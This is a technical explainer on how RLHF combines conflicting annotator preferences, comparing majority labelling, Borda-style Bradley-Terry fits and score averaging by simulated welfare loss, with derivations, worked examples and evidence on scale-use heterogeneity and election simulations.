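# Ranking rules for combining conflicting human feedback by simulated welfare loss

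## How conflicting labels are combined, and how a simulation scores the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Chatbot developers use it because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for the response's quality. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. Developers now combine RLHF with other stages of training, in which the model imitates example answers or practices on problems whose solutions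 a program can check. RLHF is used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

The annotators who supply the judgments often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two public datasets. Annotators had opposed preferences on 39% of the roughly 10,000 response pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These figures exclude pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs and traced most of the disagreements to matters such as length, level of detail or an ambiguous prompt, and only a minority to mistakes.

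How a developer should combine conflicting labels depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats combining annotations as a separate step between collecting them and fitting the reward model, and distinguishes several roles that annotators might play. If they try to answer as the designers would, disagreement is noise, and a majority vote is a sensible way to filter it out. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, the designers want to know how opinion is split, and a percentage records that better than a yes or no. If they act as representatives with some authority over the system, the choice between majority and percentage becomes a question of fairness.

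In the last two cases the problem is one of voting. A standard reward model gives each response a single number, so it ranks the responses whether or not the annotators agree, and the procedure has to determine whose preference prevails. Most of the possible ways to do this have names in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training loss is an implicit voting rule, even if its designers never thought of it as one. Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe the limits of the analogy with elections in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a handful, and the resulting function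 must score responses nobody has judged. A simulation can isolate the voting problem by using a short list of responses to a single prompt.

### Four ways of handling a split vote

Most preference data are comparisons: an annotator sees two responses and picks one. The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that response $y$ beats response $z$ depends only on the gap between their rewards,

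$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 between two responses gives each an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Some datasets, such as HelpSteer2, instead contain ratings from annotators who score each response separately from 1 to 5. Training on these ratings minimises the squared difference between the predicted scores and the annotators' scores.

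Majority labelling replaces the votes on each pair with the side that most annotators chose, and discards the size of the majority before the reward model is trained. It needs several votes on the same pair, preferably an odd number. Zhang and colleagues describe it as standard practice. With few votes, the label can be arbitrary. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts label each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagree on 50.1% of the items, so the tie-breaking rule decides the expert "majority" on half the dataset.

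The Borda score of a response is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The developer can estimate it by pooling comparisons alone, without collecting repeat votes on every pair. Soft labels are closely related: the developer records the vote share on each pair (say 0.57) and trains on that share.

Score averaging picks the response with the highest mean rating. It requires numerical ratings, and annotators must mean the same thing by the same number. An annotator's utility for a response is a number for how good that response is for them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that least-squares regression on annotators' utilities recovers exactly the average utility of each response, because the number with the smallest mean squared distance from a set of numbers is their mean.

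A distributional reward model predicts a spread of utilities for each response rather than a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues define two forms, one that outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve and one that spreads probability over a fixed list of utility levels. Both are trained on ordinary comparisons to make the recorded choices probable. The training data must keep the individual votes, because a majority label erases the disagreement that the model is supposed to learn. Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the utilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two coarse labels per response, one for whether it clears a low bar of quality and one for whether it clears a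 high bar. Even with a perfect distributional model, someone still has to decide whether to rank responses by the mean, the median or a cautious low percentile.

### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

Majority labelling and score averaging are deliberate choices, whereas fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled votes of people who disagree applies the Borda rule even if no one chose it. The short proof here follows *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which traces the proof's central identity to Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments.

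Fix a prompt. Let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw responses for comparison, and let $P(y \succ z)$ now stand for the actual share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The Borda score is

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[P(y \succ z)].$$

Suppose the labels are unlimited and the reward model is flexible enough to give every response its own number. The fit then minimises

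$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\,[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))].$$

Vary the reward of one response $y$ and hold the others fixed. Since $P(y \succ z) + P(z \succ y) = 1$, the derivative simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)].$$

At the minimum this is zero, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))].$$

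The average always runs over the same alternatives, so the right-hand side is the same function of $r(y)$ for every response. This function is strictly increasing, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The fit reproduces each response's average winning rate, but it can reverse the result of a particular contest.

Suppose majority labelling is applied before the rewards are fitted. Each share $P(y \succ z)$ becomes 1 if more than half the annotators prefer $y$, 0 if fewer do, and one half for a tie, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The proof still applies because it does not depend on where the shares come from, and the fitted rewards now rank responses by the average of these new values. That average is the fraction of majority contests a response wins, so the ranking is the Copeland rule, provided every response is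 equally likely to be the opponent.

If one response wins all its majority contests, fitting the data pushes its reward towards infinity and the loss has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards to fix this, and they prove that the penalty preserves the ranking by Borda score. They also note that the Borda and Copeland rankings both follow from the same table of vote shares. A developer who keeps the shares can therefore choose between the rules later, but majority labels alone are enough only for the Copeland ranking.

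The distinction is less clear when each pair has only one annotator, because a single label is its own majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that, under this assumption, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response head to head.

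A more serious limit is that the equivalence assumes each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that no reward that is linear in fixed features can implement the Borda count in general. Halpern and colleagues describe populations in which every annotator prefers one response to another, but the fitted linear reward ranks the two in the opposite order. The equivalence therefore describes the target of the training loss, which a trained network may not reach.

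*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this aim, using an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, but red wins the Borda count, which adds up pairwise wins, by seven to six. The paper describes this outcome as counterintuitive. But rankings alone cannot show that red is a mistake, because judging which rule did well requires knowing how strongly people hold their preferences. If the three barely prefer blue to red while the other two detest blue, red serves the group better.

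### Seven annotators and three winners

Suppose, then, that seven annotators score three responses, and that their comparisons follow their scores without error.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from each of four annotators | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Scores from each of two annotators | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Scores from one annotator | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
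| Mean score | 3.43 | 4.43 | 4.86 |

Response A beats both B and C by four votes to three, so it is the Condorcet winner, and majority labelling picks it. B beats C by six to one. Pooling the votes gives B nine wins out of a possible fourteen, against eight for A and four for C, so the Borda rule picks B. The rule typically rewards broad acceptability, and nobody ranks B last. Averaging picks C because of a single rating of 10.

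Solving the Bradley-Terry conditions directly for these votes, with the reward of C set at 0, gives A a reward of about 0.82 and B about 1.02. The fitted model therefore gives A a 45% chance of beating B, although four of the seven annotators (57%) prefer A. A distributional model trained on the scores would not determine the top choice by itself, because ranking its output by the mean puts C first and ranking by the median puts A first.

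If the scores are true utilities on a common scale, the welfare of a response is its average utility, shown in the last row of the table. A rule's welfare loss is the welfare of the best response minus that of the response the rule picked. C is the best response, and averaging picks it, so averaging has no welfare loss.

Now suppose that the last annotator exaggerates, and their true utilities are 0, 0.5 and 5, half the scores they reported. The votes and reported scores stay the same, so all three rules make the same picks as before. But average utility is now 3.43 for A, 4.36 for B and 4.14 for C, so B is best.

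| Rule | Response picked | Welfare loss, scores taken as true utilities | Welfare loss, last annotator's utilities halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labelling | A | 1.43 | 0.93 |
| Borda score | B | 0.43 | 0 |
| Score averaging | C | 0 | 0.21 |

If the last annotator's true utilities are $k$ times the reported scores, the seven utilities for C add up to $24 + 10k$ and those for B to $30 + k$, so C is best when $k$ exceeds two thirds. Whether Borda or averaging ranks higher therefore depends on $k$, which does not appear in the data. Majority labelling ranks last for every positive $k$, because A has a lower total than both B and C.

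### The simulation recipe

Nobody can fill in the columns of losses for real annotators, because the true utilities are not observed. A simulation uses invented utilities, so the losses can be calculated.

1. Choose a utility model, the probability distribution from which the simulated annotators get their utilities, and draw a number $u_i(y)$ for every annotator $i$ and response $y$.
2. Generate labels from those utilities. For a comparison, pick two responses and a random annotator, and let the annotator prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z)))$. The choice sharpness $\beta$ sets how strictly the answers follow utility: near zero they are coin flips, and at high values they are almost certain. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models annotation in this way, with a random annotator and a Bradley-Terry answer. For a rating, convert $u_i(y)$ to a number on the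 rating scale.
3. Give each rule the labels, and only the labels, and note which response it picks.
4. Return to the utilities from the first step, find the response with the highest average, and record how far each rule's pick falls short of it.
5. Repeat with fresh utilities many times and average the results.

The recipe ends with picking a response. Actual training instead shifts a language model's probabilities towards high-reward responses, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Halpern and colleagues observe that when training pushes strongly towards reward, a small gap in reward can move a large amount of probability. When two responses are nearly tied, the kind of case on which rules differ, the model may then produce one of them almost every time.

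Researchers report the shortfall in several forms. Write $W(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(y)$ for the welfare of a response among $n$ annotators, $\hat{y}$ for the response that the rule picks, $W^*$ for the highest welfare on offer and $\overline{W}$ for the average welfare of all the responses, which is what a random choice would achieve. Then

$$\text{welfare loss} = W^* - W(\hat{y}),$$

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[W(\hat{y}) - \overline{W}]}{\mathbb{E}\,[W^* - \overline{W}]},$$

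$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{u \text{ consistent with the labels}} \frac{W^*}{W(\hat{y})}.$$

Welfare loss, which much of the literature calls regret, is measured in units of utility, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how large utilities are in the model. Efficiency is unit-free because it is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the rule achieved. Its formula uses averages over the repeated draws. For the single draw in the example, with scores as true utilities, efficiency is 100% for averaging, 31% for Borda and −131% for majority labelling. The negative figure means that the majority's choice served the seven annotators worse than a random pick among the three responses would have on average.

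Distortion is a worst-case welfare ratio. The analyst takes the labels as given and searches all the utilities that could have produced them for the case in which the rule performs worst, with no utility model and no averaging over draws. Dai and Fleisig explain distortion as a measure of suboptimality relative to information unavailable to the rule. For example, the worst case for a Bradley-Terry fit grows at least in proportion to choice sharpness. The ratio needs utilities that are never negative and have a meaningful zero, and Halpern and colleagues restrict them to the range from 0 to 1. Without such a convention, the ratio is easy to manipulate by adding a constant to every utility, which changes nobody's preferences. In the example, the best welfare is 1.42 times that of A. Adding 10 to every utility lowers the ratio to 1.11 but leaves welfare loss and efficiency unchanged.

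### What the recipe takes for granted

Every step of the recipe contains a decision about what people are like, and each decision can favour a rule.

The utility model determines how widely intensities vary, where intensity is how much better one response is than another for the people who prefer it. The result in the example depends on one annotator with a gap of nine points between C and B, while everyone else has a gap of one. Such annotators are rare when the model draws all utilities from a narrow range and common when it has long tails, so rules that ignore intensity lose more welfare under a long-tailed model.

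The model also specifies how utilities correlate across annotators. The simplest choice is to draw every utility independently from one distribution. In a large population, individual differences then cancel, so all the responses have nearly the same average utility (the differences shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$) and every rule's welfare loss is close to zero. With groups of like-minded annotators, such as the four who favour A, average utilities still differ in a large population, so choosing a worse response still loses welfare.

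Adding utilities across people assumes that the utilities are comparable, so that a point for one annotator is worth a point for another. The word "half" in the second version of the example has meaning only under this assumption. Even if utilities are comparable, annotators can use a rating scale differently, giving different numbers to the same intensity, as the exaggerating annotator does. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the choice of rating scale, along with the mix of annotators and the handling of disagreement, changed how the trained model behaved. If a simulation feeds true utilities to score averaging as though they were ratings, averaging has zero loss by construction, so its lower loss is not evidence that it works better than the other rules.

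Noise also matters because it makes vote shares partly reflect how strongly people prefer an option. When choices follow utility exactly, an annotator who prefers C to B by nine points and one who prefers B to C by one point cast equal votes. With a choice sharpness $\beta$ of 1, the first almost always votes for C, while the second votes for B only 73% of the time. Real annotators are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 cases, where coin flips would agree about half the time. The sample is small, but the result is far from the perfect consistency that noise-free simulations assume. Using a single value of $\beta$ for everyone also looks unrealistic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured the inconsistency of individual annotators in a dataset of harm ratings and found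 a continuous range, with no separate group of careless annotators whom a developer could remove.

The designer of a simulation also decides which responses are compared. A response's Borda score is an average over its opponents, so it depends on which opponents are chosen. If C is removed from the example, Borda agrees with the majority on A, even though no annotator has changed their mind. If C makes up a share $w$ of the responses drawn for comparison and A and B divide the rest equally, B has the higher Borda score only when $w$ is above one fifth. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem for language models, which generate many near-copies of the same answer and so skew the comparisons in ways that have little to do with human preference. The Copeland rule's choice is more stable in this example because A wins all of its pairwise comparisons.

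Finally, the recipe assumes that annotators report honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can gain by misreporting under the Borda rule, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves a manipulability result for RLHF on anonymous data. In the example, if two of A's four supporters falsely rank C above B, A wins the Borda count with eight pairwise wins, against seven for B and six for C. Averaging is even more vulnerable, since a single supporter of B can bring C's mean below B's by lowering C's score from 4 to 0. Majority labelling resists manipulation here because four of the seven annotators put A first, so the other three cannot change the result by misreporting. A simulation with honest annotators does not measure this advantage.

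## Two responses and many annotators: majority vote against averaged scores

In the seven-annotator example, the best response depended on whether one annotator's score of 10 reflected a strong preference or a habit of exaggerating. In a real dataset, any annotator might exaggerate or understate. A simulation with only two responses can cover all these cases and is simple enough to solve with algebra instead of random draws. The solution below is an original calculation, not a published result, but it uses only standard tools.

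Suppose that $n$ annotators compare responses A and B, and each independently favours A or B with equal probability. Annotator $i$ has a true intensity $m_i$, the gap in utility between the two responses, but reports a gap of $m_i k_i$. The factor $k_i$ is the annotator's scale use, so someone with $k = 2$ doubles every gap. Both $m$ and $k$ are lognormal (their logarithms follow bell curves), independent of each other, and have a median of 1. The variance of $\log m$ is $s^2$ and the variance of $\log k$ is $t^2$. With a log-variance of 0.8, about two thirds of values fall between 0.41 and 2.4. With a log-variance of 0.2, the range is 0.64 to 1.6.

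A rule raises each report to the power $p$, adds up the results for each response and picks the response with the larger total. With $p = 0$ every report counts as 1, so the rule is majority vote. With $p = 1$ it is score averaging. Values in between compress the scores. At $p = 1/2$ the rule adds square roots, so a report 100 times as large counts only 10 times as much. Suppose three annotators favour A with reports of 1 each, and two favour B with reports of 4 and 0.25. Majority vote picks A by 3 to 2, averaging picks B by 4.25 to 3, and the square-root rule picks A by 3 to 2.5.

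Developers often choose $p = 0$ even when they have better data. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of several major open RLHF projects ask annotators for graded comparisons, for instance on a scale from −4 to 4 without a zero. They then keep only the direction of each preference, or the direction and the ties, and train the reward model as though they were averaging the remaining labels.

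### Deriving the efficiency

Let $\varepsilon_i$ be $+1$ if annotator $i$ favours A and $-1$ if the annotator favours B. The true total advantage of A and the total that the rule computes are

$$X = \sum_i \varepsilon_i m_i, \qquad Y = \sum_i \varepsilon_i (m_i k_i)^p.$$

A is the better response when $X$ is positive, and the rule picks A when $Y$ is positive. A random choice gains nothing on average, so efficiency is $\mathbb{E}[X\,\mathrm{sign}(Y)]\,/\,\mathbb{E}|X|$.

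By the central limit theorem, the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ approaches a two-dimensional bell curve with some correlation $\rho$ as $n$ grows. In this limit, $X$ equals a multiple of $Y$ plus a remainder that is independent of $Y$ and averages zero. The remainder adds nothing to $\mathbb{E}[X\,\mathrm{sign}(Y)]$, which therefore equals $\rho\,\mathbb{E}|X|$, so the efficiency for many annotators is $\rho$.

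Since the signs $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, the cross terms between different annotators average to zero, which leaves

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^{1+p}]\;\mathbb{E}[k^p]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[m^2]\;\mathbb{E}[m^{2p}]\;\mathbb{E}[k^{2p}]}}.$$

For lognormal variables with median 1, $\mathbb{E}[m^q] = e^{q^2 s^2/2}$ and $\mathbb{E}[k^q] = e^{q^2 t^2/2}$. Substituting these and collecting the exponents gives

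$$\text{efficiency} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p)^2 s^2 + p^2 t^2\right]\right).$$

The term with $s^2$ is the loss from ignoring real differences in intensity, which only majority vote does. The term with $t^2$ is the loss from mistaking differences in scale use for real differences in intensity, which only averaging does. Averaging therefore beats majority vote exactly when true intensities vary more than scale use does.

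That comparison doesn't depend on the distributions being lognormal. For any distributions with finite variance, the general formula gives majority vote an efficiency of $1/\sqrt{1 + c_m^2}$ and averaging an efficiency of $1/\sqrt{1 + c_k^2}$, where $c_m$ and $c_k$ are the standard deviations of $m$ and $k$ divided by their means. Majority vote is therefore less efficient than averaging exactly when $c_m > c_k$.

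### The same reports, the opposite ranking

| Rule | $s^2 = 0.8$, $t^2 = 0.2$ | $s^2 = 0.2$, $t^2 = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote ($p = 0$) | 67% | 90% |
| Square-root rule ($p = 1/2$) | 88% | 88% |
| Score averaging ($p = 1$) | 90% | 67% |

The logarithm of a report is $\log m + \log k$, so its variance is $s^2 + t^2 = 1$ in both columns. The reports have the same distribution in both, so a developer could not determine which column applies by running a statistical test on them.

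Efficiency depends on how often a rule picks the better response and on how much welfare is lost when it picks the worse one, so an efficiency of 67% doesn't mean that the rule is right 67% of the time. With $s^2 = 0.8$ and $t^2 = 0.2$, majority vote picks the better response in 73% of large groups and averaging does so in 86%.

If a developer knew the split, the best exponent would be $p = s^2/(s^2 + t^2)$, which is 0.8 for the left column and 0.2 for the right. It achieves 92% in each, and no other way of weighting the reports does better in a large group. The square-root rule achieves 88% in each, and a developer can use it without knowing the split, because at $p = 1/2$ the formula reduces to $e^{-(s^2 + t^2)/8}$, which depends only on the total. Every other exponent falls below 88% for some split with the same total. Majority vote falls to 61% if all the variation is real, and averaging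 falls to 61% if it is all scale use.

The square-root rule also has the highest average efficiency if the two columns are equally likely. Expected welfare loss is lowest at a slightly higher exponent, about 0.6, because errors lose more welfare in the left column, where intensities vary widely.

### Losses that shrink with more annotators, and losses that do not

Neither response has a built-in lead in this population. One of them comes out ahead only because, by chance, it has more supporters or keener ones. As with any independent draws, this chance advantage shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ per annotator. The expected welfare loss is

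$$\frac{1 - \rho}{2}\; e^{s^2} \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

With $s^2 = 0.8$ and $t^2 = 0.2$, the loss is about $0.29/\sqrt{n}$ for majority vote and $0.08/\sqrt{n}$ for averaging. In a population whose median intensity is 1, the losses are 0.029 and 0.008 with 100 annotators, and a tenth of that with 10,000. Majority vote's efficiency is 67% in both cases, even though the choice between the two responses hardly matters when $n$ is large. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, makes the same objection to a common election model in which every voter's utilities are independent draws from one distribution.

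In a population where 80% of people prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 6, choosing A gives an average gain of 0.8 and choosing B gives 1.2. A majority vote of the whole population picks A and loses 0.4 per person, regardless of the population's size. If the developer instead asks a random panel of five, majority vote picks A 94% of the time and loses 0.38 per person on average. A larger panel increases the average loss because it is more likely to have a majority that prefers A.

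Averaging accurate reports picks B if the whole population votes. With a random panel of five it picks B only 67% of the time, because about one panel in three contains no supporter of B. Its expected loss is 0.13, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The square-root rule fails here, as majority vote does, because it gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of only $0.2 \times \sqrt{6} \approx 0.49$. B wins only when the exponent $p$ exceeds 0.77. The case for compressing scores is therefore strongest when the population is close to evenly balanced, and compression can pick the wrong response when a minority has a strong preference.

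Pivato gives a general condition for when a majority picks the better of two options, based on each person's utility for A minus their utility for B. The majority prefers A if the median difference is positive, and A gives more total welfare if the mean difference is positive, so the majority is right exactly when the median and mean have the same sign. In the example, the median is +1 and the mean is −0.4. The signs always agree if the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero, or if the differences follow a bell curve with a nonzero mean, but the 80/20 population meets neither condition.

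Differences in how people use the scale do less lasting damage than ignoring intensities, provided the differences are unrelated to what people prefer. If everyone's $k$ comes from the same distribution, $k$ inflates both camps' average reports by the same factor, so averaging still picks B in a large enough population. Pivato proves more generally that simple averaging comes arbitrarily close to the best option as the population grows, even if random errors and unknown conversion factors distort the utilities as each voter measures them. The errors and factors must be independent, and the expected conversion factor must be the same for everyone. The guarantee can require many voters. In one worked example, 600,000 are enough for a 99% probability that the chosen option falls short of the best by no more than about 1% of the total utility range. The proof uses a conservative inequality, so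 smaller groups may often be enough.

Averaging can pick the wrong option if people with different opinions also use the rating scale differently. Suppose that the 20% report 6 but really prefer B by only 3. A is then better by 0.2, and majority vote correctly picks it, but averaging picks B however many people take part. Adding annotators doesn't stop majority vote from ignoring a minority's strong preferences, or averaging from counting a minority's exaggerated scores in full.

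### Where the calculation stops applying

With two responses, majority labelling, the Copeland rule and the Borda score all make the same choice, so the calculation cannot compare them or show how the choice of opponents affects a result. Rescaling each annotator's scores to run from 0 to 1, a common step in election simulations, turns averaging into majority vote when there are two responses. With more responses, rescaling preserves some information about the intensity of preferences.

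The formula describes large groups, but most datasets have only a few labels per pair. With one annotator, every rule picks correctly. With two, the integrals have exact solutions. For $s^2 = 0.2$ and $t^2 = 0.8$, averaging achieves 89% and majority vote 80%. In a large group, their order is reversed. Half of all two-person votes are ties, which majority vote breaks at random, while averaging can still use the scores.

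Long tails slow the convergence. Kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight, is 3 for a bell curve, about 55 for a single signed report in the table, and still 13 for the sum of five such reports. If the log-variance of the reports were 2 instead of 1, even the sum of 1,000 reports would have a kurtosis of 6. A few extreme annotators then dominate many of the totals, and the limiting percentages poorly predict the result for any one panel.

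The calculation also assumes that annotators never mistake which response they prefer, and that the intensity of their preferences is unrelated to how much of the scale they use. If people who care more also use more of the scale, the best exponent moves closer to 1/2. For example, if the logarithms of $m$ and $k$ follow a joint normal distribution with a covariance of 0.1, the best exponent changes from 0.8 to 0.75 in the left column of the table and from 0.2 to 0.25 in the right.

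### How much people differ in their use of a scale

Survey researchers have studied scale use for decades. *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, by Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, describes respondents who use only the middle of a scale and others who keep to the upper or lower end, and builds a statistical model with separate scale and location effects for each person. The problem is the same as in the table above, because we can't tell from ratings alone whether a person with widely spread answers has strong feelings or just tends to use more of the scale.

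Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, got around this by asking people to rate things that are the same for everyone. Their main sample was 3,358 online workers in the United States, who rated their own lives from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions, such as how dark a grey circle was or how good life would be in a short written scenario. Since everybody judged the same circle, consistent differences in the answers reflect how people use the scale. The researchers summarised each person's scale use by a shift, which moves all ratings up or down, and a stretch, which multiplies the distances between them.

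The shift had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. When one annotator rates both responses, the shift cancels because it moves both scores by the same amount, so the factor $k$ corresponds to the stretch. The stretch had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.29, with 95% of people between 0.4 and 1.6. A lognormal variable with that relative spread has $t^2 \approx 0.08$, so score averaging would achieve 96% efficiency in the balanced population. Majority vote could match that only if the standard deviation of true intensities were at most 29% of their mean, a narrow spread. If intensities were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, majority vote would achieve 87% efficiency.

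These figures favour averaging, but they probably understate the problem. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. If the squared relative spread of $k$ grows in proportion, averaging falls to about 94%. Random error is a larger concern. The error in a single answer to a calibration question had a standard deviation of about 16 points, not counting differences in how people perceived the item. If ratings of AI responses were equally noisy, an annotator whose true rating of A was ten points above that of B would rate B higher about a third of the time.

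Unemployed respondents also stretched the scale more and frequent churchgoers stretched it less, although demographic traits together explained only 14% of the variation in scale use. People who stretched the scale more tended to be less satisfied with their lives, and correcting for this raised average life satisfaction from 65.9 to 66.9. An error of one point would rarely change which of two responses wins, but a larger sample would not reduce it.

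This habit is stable, with about 88% of the variance in stretch persisting among the 2,472 people who answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. When a few dozen annotators label thousands of pairs, the same people therefore exaggerate throughout the dataset, and more labels from them do not average out their scale use as labels from new annotators would. A developer could in principle measure each annotator's stretch and correct for it, but Benjamin and colleagues found that even 18 calibration questions gave only a rough estimate for one person. They recommend correcting group statistics instead of individual answers.

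Raters can also distort scores in ways that a stretch does not capture. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) compares several survey designs, including one that tells a random subset of respondents to treat a life-satisfaction scale as linear, and finds consistent evidence that people don't use the scale linearly unless told to. If annotators compress large differences when they report them, plain averaging is already partly a compressed rule. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places language models on a scale of hate-speech ratings calibrated to human judgments, and finds that all the models flag content more readily than the median human rater. The study models this severity as a shift, so it matters mainly when different raters score the two responses.

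The nearest evidence on AI feedback comes from Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025). They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, across more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and divided each labeller's answers by that labeller's standard deviation. The resulting distribution had a single peak and tails that fell off quickly, with little sign of the extreme values that a wide lognormal produces. But the division gives every labeller the same spread, which assumes that labellers' spreads differ only because they use the scale differently. That is reasonable for Whitfill and Slocum's purpose, which is to recover a single developer's preferences. A developer who wants the labellers' average welfare, however, would lose any real differences in how much labellers care. Benjamin and colleagues criticise this kind of standardisation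 for the same reason.

Kagrecha and colleagues show that graded scores contain useful information about raters' habits. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes, and trained a model to predict how half of them would answer from the answers of people in the other half. With five-point answers, the model needed 44% fewer people than a simple average to reach the same accuracy, but with yes-or-no answers it had almost no advantage. One likely reason is that a low score from a habitually harsh rater is different evidence about other people's opinions than the same score from a lenient one. However, the model predicts what other people will report, and those reports also depend on how each person uses the scale. Better predictions therefore don't separate $s^2$ from $t^2$. Separating them would take something like the grey circle, an item that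 everyone is known to experience in the same way.

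## Election simulations that rank voting rules by lost utility

Comparing the Borda score with the Copeland rule requires at least three responses. Election researchers have run such comparisons since the 1970s, with voters in place of annotators and candidates in place of responses. They call score averaging range voting or score voting, and they call any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, such as Copeland's, a Condorcet method. They also test rules that require each voter to consider all the candidates. Voters name one candidate in plurality voting and as many as they like in approval voting, and under both rules the candidate named most often wins. Instant runoff has voters rank the candidates, then repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to the next choice on each ballot.

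Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) summarise the early work in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*. Weber (1978) drew each voter's utility for each candidate independently from a uniform distribution. Researchers call this kind of model an impartial culture because every ranking of the candidates is equally likely for every voter. Bordley (1983) added normal distributions and let voters' preferences correlate. Merrill (1984) repeated Weber's method and added a spatial model, in which voters and candidates have positions on political issues and voters prefer candidates close to them. All three found that Borda and approval voting did relatively well and plurality did badly, but they compared only a few rules.

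The voter model also determined how often a Condorcet winner existed. No such winner exists when majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. According to Accurate Democracy, a website on voting methods, Merrill found cycles in 47.5% of elections with 10 candidates and 25 voters scattered at random over the issues. With 5 candidates and 200 voters drawn from a bell curve, cycles occurred in less than 1% of elections.

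### Smith's Bayesian regret study

None of these early studies included score averaging. The mathematician Warren Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, added it to a much larger comparison of about 30 rules, with some rules counted separately for honest and strategic voters. Smith's measure, Bayesian regret, is expected welfare loss with utilities summed over voters instead of averaged. *Bayesian Regret for Dummies* describes it as "expected avoidable human unhappiness".

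Smith generated utilities in six ways. Two were impartial cultures, which drew utilities from either a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or a normal distribution. In the other four, every voter and candidate had a position between −1 and 1 on each of one to four issues. To get a voter's utility for a candidate, Smith multiplied their positions on each issue, added up the products and added random noise. Combining the six ways of generating utilities with six sizes of electorate (5 to 200 voters) and four numbers of candidates (2 to 5) gives 144 settings. Smith simulated at least 666,666 elections for each setting, so random error is negligible and any doubt about the results comes from the models.

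The table gives regrets for one setting with five candidates, 20 voters and uniform utilities. Efficiency is one minus the ratio of a rule's regret to that of a random choice, so for averaging it is 1 − 0.049/1.502, or 97%. Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* makes the same conversion. The last column is for five candidates and 50 voters with positions on two issues.

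| Rule, with honest voters | Regret, uniform utilities | Efficiency, uniform utilities | Efficiency, two issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score averaging | 0.049 | 97% | 95% |
| Borda | 0.131 | 91% | 90% |
| Copeland | 0.188 | 87% | 86% |
| Approval | 0.206 | 86% | 84% |
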